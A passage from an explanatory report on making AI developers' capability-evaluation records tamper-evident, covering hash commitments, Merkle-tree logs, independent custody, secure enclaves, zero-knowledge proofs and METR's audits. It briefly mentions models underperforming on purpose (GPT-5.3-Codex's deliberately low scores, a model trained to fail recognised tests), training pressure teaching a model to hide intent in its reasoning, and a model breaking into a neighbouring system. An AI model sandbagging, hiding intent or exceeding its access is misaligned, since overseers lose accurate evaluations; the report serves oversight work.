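A single commitment is weak evidence because outsiders don't know how many others the developer made. Suppose a developer hasn't decided in March whether its model has crossed a threshold, or would rather not say. It writes two memos, one concluding "reached" and the other "not reached", gives each its own random number and has both hashes timestamped. In September it reveals whichever memo suits it and destroys the other. The revealed memo matches its hash and the March date is genuine, but the memo is worthless as evidence because the developer could have produced an equally good one for the opposite conclusion.

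A company could use this trick to commit to all 151 possible scores on a 150-task test in less than a second. The trick also removes much of the protection against backdating, because a company that committed to enough different memos in March can wait until September to choose which one to present as its March opinion. Private timestamps make this easier, because an authority that follows RFC 3161 returns its token to the customer, and the standard doesn't require it to tell the public how many tokens the customer has requested.

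Researchers can do the same with registries by registering many similar experiments and reporting only the successes, which Yamada calls "overissuing". Editors are unlikely to notice unless they know everything a researcher has registered. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. That may have been poor paperwork, but whoever wrote the paper could have followed any of the three and said it was the plan.

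The remedy is a single public list on which the developer numbers every commitment and must eventually open all of them. Each entry gives the date, the hash, and a plain description of the model and test. A hash that isn't on the list doesn't count as a commitment. If the developer commits to both answers as, say, entries 41 and 42, then opening both shows everyone that it signed opposite conclusions in the same week, and if it opens only one, everyone can see that it hasn't opened the other.

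Each entry needs a deadline for opening, such as the model's release or one year after the commitment, whichever comes first. If a company can't open an entry, for example because it says it has lost the random number, reviewers should treat the entry as the least favourable result the test allowed. An outside party could hold a copy of each random number to guard against accidental loss. The number of entries reveals how much testing a company is doing. A company that wants to hide this can publish on a fixed schedule and use empty entries when it has no tests to record, provided that it opens those too.

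Publishing all the records could be dangerous if they include working attacks. The developer can avoid this by committing separately to the verdict, the scores and the transcripts. It can then publish the verdict and the scores, and show the transcripts only to a reviewer, who checks them against their published hash. Someone else must also keep the list or hold copies of it, so that the developer can't quietly delete an entry.

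### Has anyone done this?

There seems to be no public case of a developer or an outside evaluator committing to a capability determination, or to a score on a dangerous-capability test, in this way. The closest example is Anthropic's handling of software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, Anthropic described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it said it was publishing only a hash of the details and would reveal the rest once a repair was in place. It referred readers to its security team's blog, where *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strikingly capable at computer security tasks.

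Anthropic did this because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The hashes could also serve as evidence of when the company knew what its model could do. If Anthropic reveals a serious flaw next year and the details match a hash from 7 April, it can't claim to have first learned of it in May. The match wouldn't show that the model found the flaw without human help, or that Anthropic didn't know about it in February.

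The example also suggests that the work involved isn't what stops developers. A company that can hash the details of many software flaws on the day of a launch could hash a one-page determination on the day its committee signs it.

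## Independent custody and append-only logs

A developer's numbered list of commitments is useful only if the developer can't rewrite it. If the list is a file on the company's own server, an administrator can delete entry 42 and renumber the rest, and outsiders will have no way to tell. An append-only log makes such a change detectable. The developer may still run the log on its own computers, as long as other people hold enough evidence, which can be a single hash, to show that an old entry has changed or disappeared.

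### How a hash tree works

Most append-only logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies the version described here. Suppose the company in the invented case of the three March runs keeps a log with eight entries. Entry 1 is the test plan, entry 2 identifies the checkpoint, entries 3 to 5 are the runs of 3, 4 and 5 March, entry 6 is the analysis, entry 7 is the committee's decision and entry 8 is the public summary. The software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash is left.

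| Level | Hashes | How the software computes them |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h1 = H(entry 1), and so on |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h12 = H(h1 \|\| h2), and so on |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 | h1234 = H(h12 \|\| h34), and so on |
| Root | One hash for the whole log | H(h1234 \|\| h5678) |

To prove that the log includes the 4 March run, the company gives a reviewer that entry and three hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. The reviewer then does the following:

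1. Hash the entry to get h4.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678 and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the root the reviewer already holds, the run was in the log when the company computed that root, and the reviewer has checked this without seeing the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An entry that people could guess, such as a score, needs a secret random number hashed with it, as any commitment does.

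A second kind of proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the log had six entries on 8 March, and the reviewer kept that day's root, H(h1234 || h56). A week later there are eight entries. The company supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reviewer uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to compute the new one, H(h1234 || H(h56 || h78)). If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the company had removed the 4 March run in the meantime, it could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

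A simple chain of hashes, like the one Haber and Stornetta proposed for timestamps, gives weaker protection than a chain combined with a hash tree. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype log for AI agents and tampered with it at ten positions. The chain alone exposed the edits at nine positions but missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding a hash tree exposed all ten.

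### Showing different logs to different readers

The company could also keep two logs, showing state officials one that includes the 4 March run and journalists one that omits it. Both logs would be append-only and every proof would succeed, so neither group could detect the deception alone. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues couldn't detect this kind of fork with either the chain or the tree until they also published the roots on a blockchain.

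Readers can catch the company by comparing roots. The operator of a log signs each root together with the number of entries, so two signed roots that can't belong to the same log prove cheating, and the operator can't deny having signed them. Laurie and colleagues want everyone who checks a log to exchange the signed roots they receive, a practice they call gossip, but they left the details to a later document. Officials and journalists are unlikely to exchange roots routinely.

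Independent witnesses can check the log on readers' behalf. A witness keeps the latest root hash it has approved. When the developer presents a new one, the witness asks for proof that the new log extends the old one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any root hash that lacks enough countersignatures. The witness sees only hashes, so it learns nothing confidential, and its dated countersignature also serves as a timestamp.

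Requiring more countersignatures makes it harder to get two conflicting logs accepted. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k countersignatures. Two conflicting logs need 2k countersignatures between them, and an honest witness will sign only one log, so at least 2k − n witnesses must dishonestly sign both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough if readers require three countersignatures, but it takes three if they require four.

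### What Certificate Transparency has caught

The web has used logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it confirms that the site is the bank's by checking a digital certificate, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the hack as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that an authority should not have issued.

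Several organisations operate the logs. When an authority submits a certificate, the operator returns a signed and dated receipt, promising to add the certificate to the hash tree within a fixed time. Many browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs. Website owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

In September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com without Google's permission. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the logs. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more within minutes, using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec announced a further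 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

The logs led to the discovery of Symantec's undercount, but they probably didn't hold most of the 2,645 certificates, because Google's Chrome browser then required logging for only one class of certificate. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. AI developers also investigate their own incidents, and Symantec's first count suggests that outsiders should want an independent way to check the results.

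Someone also has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs to look up website addresses. The certificates sat in public logs until outsiders noticed them in September 2025. Zhang (2025) reported them on a public mailing list in *Incident Report*. Cloudflare operates logs and sells a monitoring service, yet it admitted that its own monitoring had "failed three times". It also called the detection lucky, because most software that uses such services doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

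Logs sometimes break by accident. In June 2021, monitors found one wrong bit in one hash in a log with more than 65 million entries. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that nobody could repair it without breaking the hash function, so the log had to close. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) argues that the error had no effect on web users. In 2025, an overloaded database apparently lost entries from another log, and the operator recommended retiring that log (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). AI developers could enter each record in two logs, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy the evidence or look like a cover-up.

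The comparison with AI has a limit, though. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless to their holders. A regulator could similarly reject any test score that comes without proof that the test is in the log. That would stop a company from relying on an unlogged reassuring test, but the company could still leave an alarming test out of the log and never mention it.

### Who should hold the documents

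Witnesses protect the hashes in a log but not the documents that were hashed. If a developer loses or destroys a transcript, the log proves only that the transcript once existed, so someone else may need to hold a copy.

| Arrangement | Who can read the documents | Who can delete them | Dangerous or commercially sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own log with outside witnesses | The developer, and anyone it or a court allows | The developer, though the hashes remain | Stays inside the company |
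| Escrow with an auditor | The developer and the auditor, within the terms of their contract | Neither can delete the other's copy | Thieves have a second place to look |
| Deposit with a government institute | The developer and authorised officials | Neither can delete the other's copy, though the law may set an end date | Officials can restrict access, but the developer has to trust them with its secrets |

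Developers would find the first arrangement easiest to accept. It lets investigators check whether a document has changed since the developer logged it, but only if the developer still has the document and produces it. If the developer says a disk failure destroyed the April transcripts, investigators can prove the loss but can't recover the contents.

Escrow fixes that, but the auditor is paid by the developer and may have agreed to ask permission before showing anyone the documents. The contract would have to name the events that allow their release, such as a subpoena or a dispute over a determination. A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't depend on the developer's fees. But developers may fear that officials will pass the records to prosecutors, and a store holding several companies' working cyberattacks would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

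Encryption reduces these risks. The developer can encrypt each document before depositing it and divide the key into three parts, any two of which can open the document. If the developer, the custodian and a retired judge each hold one part, the custodian can't read anything alone, and the developer can't block a release that the other two support. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can open only those three. They warn that this protection depends on cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it.

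Even the length of a record can reveal something about its contents, since the transcript of a long cyberattack takes up more space than a refusal. Kao's evidence records are therefore all the same size.

A custodian of encrypted files also can't tell whether a file contains a real transcript or junk, but it could ask the developer to decrypt a random sample. If 5% of the files were junk, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

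### What brokers and drug makers have to keep

Two American industries have decades of experience with such rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep certain records, including business messages, for set periods. From 1997, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have had the option of using a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and that can recreate the original record.

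The SEC also required such firms to give a third party access to the records, and that party had to promise to supply them to regulators if the firm didn't. Firms can now appoint one of their own executives to make the promise instead, which is cheaper. A similar change for AI developers would defeat the purpose of independent custody if a developer's executives had approved the determination in dispute.

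In 2016 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for storing records in formats that allowed changes. Penalties have been much larger for records that never reached the archive. In September 2022 the SEC announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps. An unalterable archive would not have preserved those messages, because the firms never put them in it. An AI developer's staff could just as easily discuss a worrying result on their own phones.

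The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records in the drug industry under 21 CFR Part 11. The rule requires software to record when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry, without hiding what was there before. An electronic signature must show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. AI developers would do well to copy this last requirement, so that an engineer's review of a transcript and a committee's approval have separate dates.

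The FDA announced in 2003 that it would generally not enforce several parts of the rule, including the one on tracking changes, while it reconsidered them. It continued to enforce older rules on the underlying drug records. Its 2018 guidance on data integrity prohibits repeating a test until a sample passes. An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it reran a capability test until the score looked reassuring.

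The drug industry also has a proven case of misdated tests. Drug makers test stored batches for deterioration at fixed intervals. In 2013 the US subsidiary of the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to criminal charges as part of a $500 million settlement. According to the Department of Justice, Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA, and had often run tests only days apart when they should have been months apart. A former executive had reported the company. The fixed schedule didn't prevent the deception because the company supplied the dates itself.

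### Tests that never enter the log

An append-only log provides no evidence about a test that nobody entered. Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness is not a goal of their system, and that nobody can detect a suppressed entry from the log alone. Several methods can reduce this problem, but none removes it.

The most useful measure is to have the test software make the log entries. It can log a run before the model attempts its first task, and again when the run finishes or crashes, so staff can't see the score before deciding whether to record the run. In Racioppi's design, an AI agent can reach its tools only through a separate program that records every request, and the tools refuse any other connection. A developer could set up the servers that run its models to refuse any test without a log entry. Someone could still copy the checkpoint to another machine and test it there, unless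 secure hardware prevented it.

A 2026 draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards, would similarly combine issuing a web certificate with logging it, so that a certificate authority couldn't do one without the other.

Automatic entry limits late dating more than any other remedy. In the earlier example of a determination signed on 5 June, the software would have recorded the test on 20 April. If it also recorded each time someone opened a transcript, investigators would know that an engineer had read the results on 24 April. The company could still claim that the engineer hadn't understood them, but it would have to explain why it took another 42 days to sign the determination.

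Serial numbers make gaps in the records visible. If the log numbers the three March runs 117, 118 and 119 as they start, a reviewer who receives only 117 and 119 knows to ask for 118. This stops a company from dropping the run that first revealed a capability and dating its knowledge from a later one. But the log or an outsider has to assign the numbers, and they can't reveal the absence of a run that was never numbered.

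A fixed testing schedule makes it harder to postpone an unwelcome test. Suppose a developer promises to test its newest checkpoint every 28 days and to decide within seven days of each test whether the model has a given capability. If a model gains the capability between tests, and the next test is good enough to find it, the company has to reach a decision within 35 days of the gain. Anyone can see if a scheduled test is missing. The company could still test the model privately between the official dates and learn the result up to four weeks before the scheduled test. It could also misreport the dates, as Ranbaxy did, unless the log or a witness recorded them.

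Outsiders could also compare the log with records of computing use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre lists what its chips have been doing and inspectors verify the list. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They think most of the verification methods they cover need years of further research.

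This approach suits training runs much better than tests, because tests use far less computing power. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, while a test with 150 tasks, each taking two hours on eight chips, uses 2,400 chip-hours. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the data centre's work, the remaining 72,000 chip-hours would be enough for 30 hidden tests. In a separate cluster of 1,000 chips reserved for testing, the same 0.1% would be 720 chip-hours, which is too few for one test. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody tested the model elsewhere. If a developer may have dated a capability determination too late, a usage record could show that an unlogged job ran on 12 May, but not what staff learned from it.

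Staff may also discover a capability without running a test. For example, an engineer might ask an unreleased model to fix a bug and see it break into a neighbouring system. None of these checks would record that discovery as an evaluation.

### Systems in use and prototypes

Most recent proposals for AI audit logs concern agents that businesses use for everyday work, not tests for dangerous capabilities. The technical problem is similar, because a hacking evaluation is also a long series of actions by an agent.

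Companies already use many tools to record what their agents do, but few would satisfy a suspicious outsider. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 11 such tools and found that none offered cryptographic protection against later changes to its records. The nearest equivalent in wide use was a feature of CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud. The feature issues signed hashes of CloudTrail's log files, but these files cover requests to Amazon's services, not what a model wrote. Users also have to trust Amazon, which would be a problem if Amazon were a party to a dispute over the records.

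The more ambitious systems are still prototypes. Kao's evidence records exist as a software library that he has tested for speed. Racioppi plans to measure whether his system misses any requests, and says any gap would count as a defect. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder mainly on simulated agents, but also on 38 actions from real coding agents. The recorder added about 48 millionths of a second to each action. They estimated that publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30.

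They publish those hashes on a public blockchain so that organisations with no prior agreement can check each other's records. They acknowledge that a conventional log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. In most disputes between a developer and its regulator, the two have already done so, and a witnessed log would probably be enough.

NovaFabric recorded every model request and tool request that its tests expected. But it captured only about 65% on average of all the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. It detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, though he warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a record that is false from the start, and no later check will detect it. A developer that signed its own evaluation records would hold that key.

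## Proving that a recorded score belongs to a particular model

A log can prove that nobody has changed a score of 52% since 3 March, but not which model produced it. Most records identify the model only by a name that staff or their software put next to the result. If someone tested a weaker checkpoint under that name, the log would preserve the mislabelled result.

Readers of a system card also need to know whether the released model is the same one that was tested, since outside testers may see only a "near-final" version, as they did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

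### What counts as the same model

The simplest reliable label is a hash of the model's weights file, because it identifies the weights whatever name the company uses. But even a trivial change to the weights gives a different hash, so the hash of a near-final version would never match that of the released one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically signed history of every change to a model. This record could show that the released model is a slightly modified copy of the tested one. Someone would still have to judge whether the modification was small enough for the old score to apply.

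Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. This is called quantisation, and it can change the model's score. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 51.4% with 4-bit weights and 58.9% with 16-bit weights, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. A record therefore has to state the precision as well as the hash of the weights.

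Three methods can tie a score to a model:

| Method | Inputs | Output | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on hashed weights | The weights, their published hash, the test and the original results | A second set of results to compare with the first | The reviewer, and whoever runs the computers |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights and an encrypted test | A score, signed together with hashes of the model and test | The hardware maker |
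| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, their published hash and a test | A score, with a proof that anyone can check | No company, but the cryptography and the software have to be sound |

### Rerunning the test

A rerun works as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoint's weights.
2. Staff run the test and keep the settings and transcripts.
3. A reviewer receives access to the weights, hashes them and confirms that the hash matches.
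4. The reviewer repeats some or all of the tasks with the same settings and compares the results.

The third step is difficult because the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights. If the public can already use the model, a reviewer can rerun the test as an ordinary customer. But a reviewer with only customer access can't hash the weights, and safety filters may block a hacking test.

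An honest rerun usually won't reproduce the original transcripts. Models normally generate text partly at random, and chips can round the same calculation slightly differently each time. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change all the text after it.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *IMMACULATE*, which studies whether companies secretly serve customers a cheaper model than they advertise. Their method feeds the recorded answer through the hashed model one token at a time, instead of generating a new answer, and compares the probabilities the model gives each possible next token with those recorded during the original run.

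The gap is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. When the company honestly ran LLaMA3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the gap exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the company used less precise weights, and to 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on four models, and recording the necessary data slowed them by 1% or less. Checking an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. At 400 times, output that a model produced in two hours would take about 33 days to check, so a reviewer would probably check only a sample. They present their method as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the check on a secure Intel processor.

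The method is better suited to catching dishonest sellers than developers hiding a dangerous capability. It assumes that the company cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. The substitute models Guo and colleagues tested were also less than half the size of the real ones. They didn't test a checkpoint from a week earlier, which would probably be much harder to distinguish from the real model.

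Using less precise weights is a subtler change than substituting a smaller model, and it was hard to detect from a single answer. In the worst case, the method flagged only 1.3% of answers generated with less precise weights. At that rate, a reviewer who checked every answer on a 150-task test would have about an 86% chance of flagging at least one.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. This signed statement is an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues use attestations to connect a model, a test and a score:

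1. The enclave starts from publicly known software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor check that statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test.
4. The enclave releases one overall score and a signed statement containing the score and the two hashes, which goes into a public log.
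5. After release, the company runs the model in another enclave, which refuses to load weights whose hash doesn't match. Users receive a signed statement with each answer.

The developer never sees the test questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and users can confirm that they are talking to the model that earned the score. But the auditor gets only an overall score. That would not be enough for a hacking test, because a reviewer needs the transcript to see how the model succeeded or failed. For an evaluation record, the signed statement would also need to include a hash of the transcripts.

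The prototype ran the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. Amazon's enclaves use ordinary processors, which are far slower for this work than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

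At 1.84 tokens per second, a million tokens of output would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the run without an enclave. The prices for the enclave run give a ratio of about 48. The enclave only roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU.

GPUs with their own secure mode should be much cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues expect running a model this way to cost perhaps five times the normal amount, and Guo and colleagues cite a measured overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. The greater obstacle in 2025 was model size. Schnabl and colleagues reported that the secure mode couldn't combine several GPUs, and the largest models need many.

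Outsiders no longer have to trust the developer's account of the test, but they have to trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. A maker that leaked or misused its signing keys could vouch for tests that never happened. Researchers have also published several attacks on enclaves. Running the same test on two makers' hardware would let outsiders choose which maker to trust, but the weights could leak if either enclave failed. A company such as Google, which both designs AI chips and trains models, would be vouching for itself if it ran the test on its own hardware.

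Hacking tests add a difficulty because they involve other machines. An enclave can attest to the text the model received from a simulated network, but not that the network was working properly. Someone could make the model look weak by breaking the system it was meant to attack.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores:

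1. Software converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations. It also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the test normally and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer produces a proof that weights with the published hash gave that output for that input.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the overall score.
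5. Anyone with the small key can check the result.

Users can also challenge the developer later to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer. The developer can reply at normal speed and generate the proof afterwards.

The largest language model in South and colleagues' experiments had only 250,000 weights. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking it took 2.69 seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless several machines shared the work. Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many weights, and if the time grew in proportion, proving a single token would take nearly three years.

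Those figures are now out of date, and cryptographers have since built provers designed for language models. But Ansari judged in *Beyond Training* (September 2026) that proofs for the most capable models were still orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use. Guo and colleagues add that existing systems restrict models to whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on modern GPUs. If a model normally uses decimals, the proof therefore covers only an approximation of it.

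Another problem is that South and colleagues' basic design makes the test public, which is unsuitable for questions about weapons. A developer could hide the questions and publish only their hash, but readers can learn very little from a score on a test they can't see.

### Five checks on a record

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) provides the most useful template for an evaluation record. It describes an agency that uses a language model to help score applications for research grants. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant should be able to check that the agency used the approved versions of both.

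The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes, called a reference manifest, that identifies the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software. An enclave then scores each application and signs a bundle containing hashes of the application and the model's input and output, the output itself, an attestation and an outside timestamp. Anyone with the bundle, the manifest and the hardware maker's certificates can make five checks, which adapt easily to the invented run of 3 March:

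| Check on a grant evaluation | Check on the 3 March run |
|---|---|
| The attestation's signature is valid and traces back to the hardware maker | The test ran in genuine secure hardware |
| The model, rules and instructions match the manifest | The checkpoint, scoring rule, tools and settings match the registered plan |
| The output matches its hash | Nobody has changed the transcripts or the 52% |
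| The application matches the file the applicant submitted | The tasks are the ones in version 2.1 of the test |
| The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any dispute | The record existed before the reviewer asked for it |

None of these checks would reveal the missing run of 4 March, so the record still needs a serial number from the log. It also needs the hash of the released model, so that readers can compare it with the tested model's hash.

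The second check depends on who controls the manifest. A developer that writes its own manifest could approve a weak checkpoint and then validly prove that it had tested the approved model. Bicakci recommends giving control of the manifest to an independent body. The proposal is only a design, with no measurements of speed or cost.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible such methods would be under an international agreement on AI:

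| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report their own results | High | Under 1 year |
| Outsiders repeat the tests on the released model | Medium | Under 1 year |
| A signed history links the tested and released models | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Secure hardware shows that the tested and released models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Outsiders run tests inside secure hardware | Medium | 1–4 years |
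| Both sides use a data centre they trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Developers prove that testers drew out the model's full ability | Medium | 1–5 years |

"High" means that no major technical obstacle remains, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Self-reporting is highly feasible because companies already do it, but Scher and Thiergart think it "provides very little confidence on its own".

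That seems about right for an unreleased model, which outsiders can't test for themselves. It is a little harsh for a public one, since customers who try the model may discover that the company badly understated a score.

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, which date from late 2024. They assumed that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that those cheating would be well-resourced states. A regulator dealing with a company would probably face a weaker opponent but have much less political support.

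Ansari's taxonomy covers ways of governing AI models in use and relies on what large providers offer their customers. Ansari puts enclaves two to three years from use in this role and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten, and attributes the delay for enclaves to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. Google and Amazon, for example, both sell secure computing, but neither offers it through its main service for running AI models.

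Three of the providers, Amazon, OpenAI and Google, had services that let customers evaluate models, but none cryptographically signed the results. This suggests that signed scores are not yet normal practice, though it isn't direct evidence of how companies record their own dangerous-capability tests. These companies are capable of signing, since Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning to detect tampering if a customer sends it back.

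### A valid proof of a weak test

All three methods can authenticate a score from a bad test as well as one from a good test. A developer could run the right checkpoint in an enclave with only basic tools and one attempt per task, and the low score would still carry a valid signature. South and colleagues concede that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A proof also cannot show that the model performed as well as it could. An enclave would have signed GPT-5.3-Codex's deliberately low scores like any others. A developer could also train a model to fail whenever it recognised a particular test. The hashes would still match, because the tested and released models would be the same. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system has shown its full ability.

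A hash of the weights makes it harder for a company to explain away a better result later. Suppose the company records a score of 44% in March, along with the hash, and in September an outside team with better tools gets 75% from weights with the same hash. The company can't claim that the team tested a newer model. The same weights existed in March, although the company may not have known then what they could do.

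## Outside reviewers and auditors

Matching hashes can prove that the model a company tested in March is the one it released in September, but they can't prove when anyone at the company understood what the model could do. Outside reviewers can learn that only by questioning the staff, reading what they wrote at the time, or being present when they decide what the model can do. Companies have begun to allow some of this access, mostly on terms they set.

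### Four kinds of outside review

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities. An outsider can review the developer's report, test the model, inspect the original records, or be present while staff run tests and make decisions. In the earlier invented case, staff tested a checkpoint on 20 April, an engineer read the transcripts with alarm on 24 April, and the committee signed a determination on 5 June. Each kind of review would give a different date:

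| What the outsider does | What this can date | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the company's report | The company held the stated view by the day it sent the draft | A draft sent on 10 June shows that the committee had decided by then |
| Tests the model | The checkpoint existed by the day of the outsider's test | A tester who received the checkpoint on 22 April can show that it existed by then |
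| Inspects original records | Tests, messages and sign-offs, if the clocks are right and the archive is complete | The test log gives 20 April, and a message may give 24 April |
| Is present | Whatever happens in front of them | An evaluator in the committee room confirms 5 June |

An investigator could trace the engineer only through the original records, and only if the engineer wrote something down. An evaluator who attends only the committee meeting will honestly confirm 5 June, the date a company would prefer if it wanted to hide what it knew in April. Evaluators help much more if they are present from the start of testing and keep dated notes where the company can't change them.

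Reviewing a report is the weakest of the four for this purpose, but the reviewer's correspondence with the developer can still establish a date. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR's dated copies of both answers would show when Anthropic held each view.

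The spring 2026 review also shows that Anthropic had told METR about the missing answer in its staff survey by 27 April, because METR described the gap in the review it sent the company that day. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before METR published its evaluation. Sato, who works at METR, lists some context about that report among the passages redacted from the published version. METR's copy could refute any claim by OpenAI that it learned of the report's contents only after 7 August.

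### How METR's terms changed

METR has reviewed more of AI developers' private evaluation records than most outsiders, and the terms of its access have changed several times. A pilot review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The team saw the unredacted draft, an internal critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed the company's autonomy threshold. These materials are close to the record behind a capability determination, but METR used them to judge whether Anthropic's argument held up and didn't try to date the decision.

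METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. For example, Anthropic had to say whether anyone had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. A false answer could embarrass the company, especially because METR asked it to let employees read its answers. But none of the assumptions covered when staff first saw something or when the company reached a decision.

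To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five employees knew of a misstatement, interviewing one employee at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so the actual chances are probably lower. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

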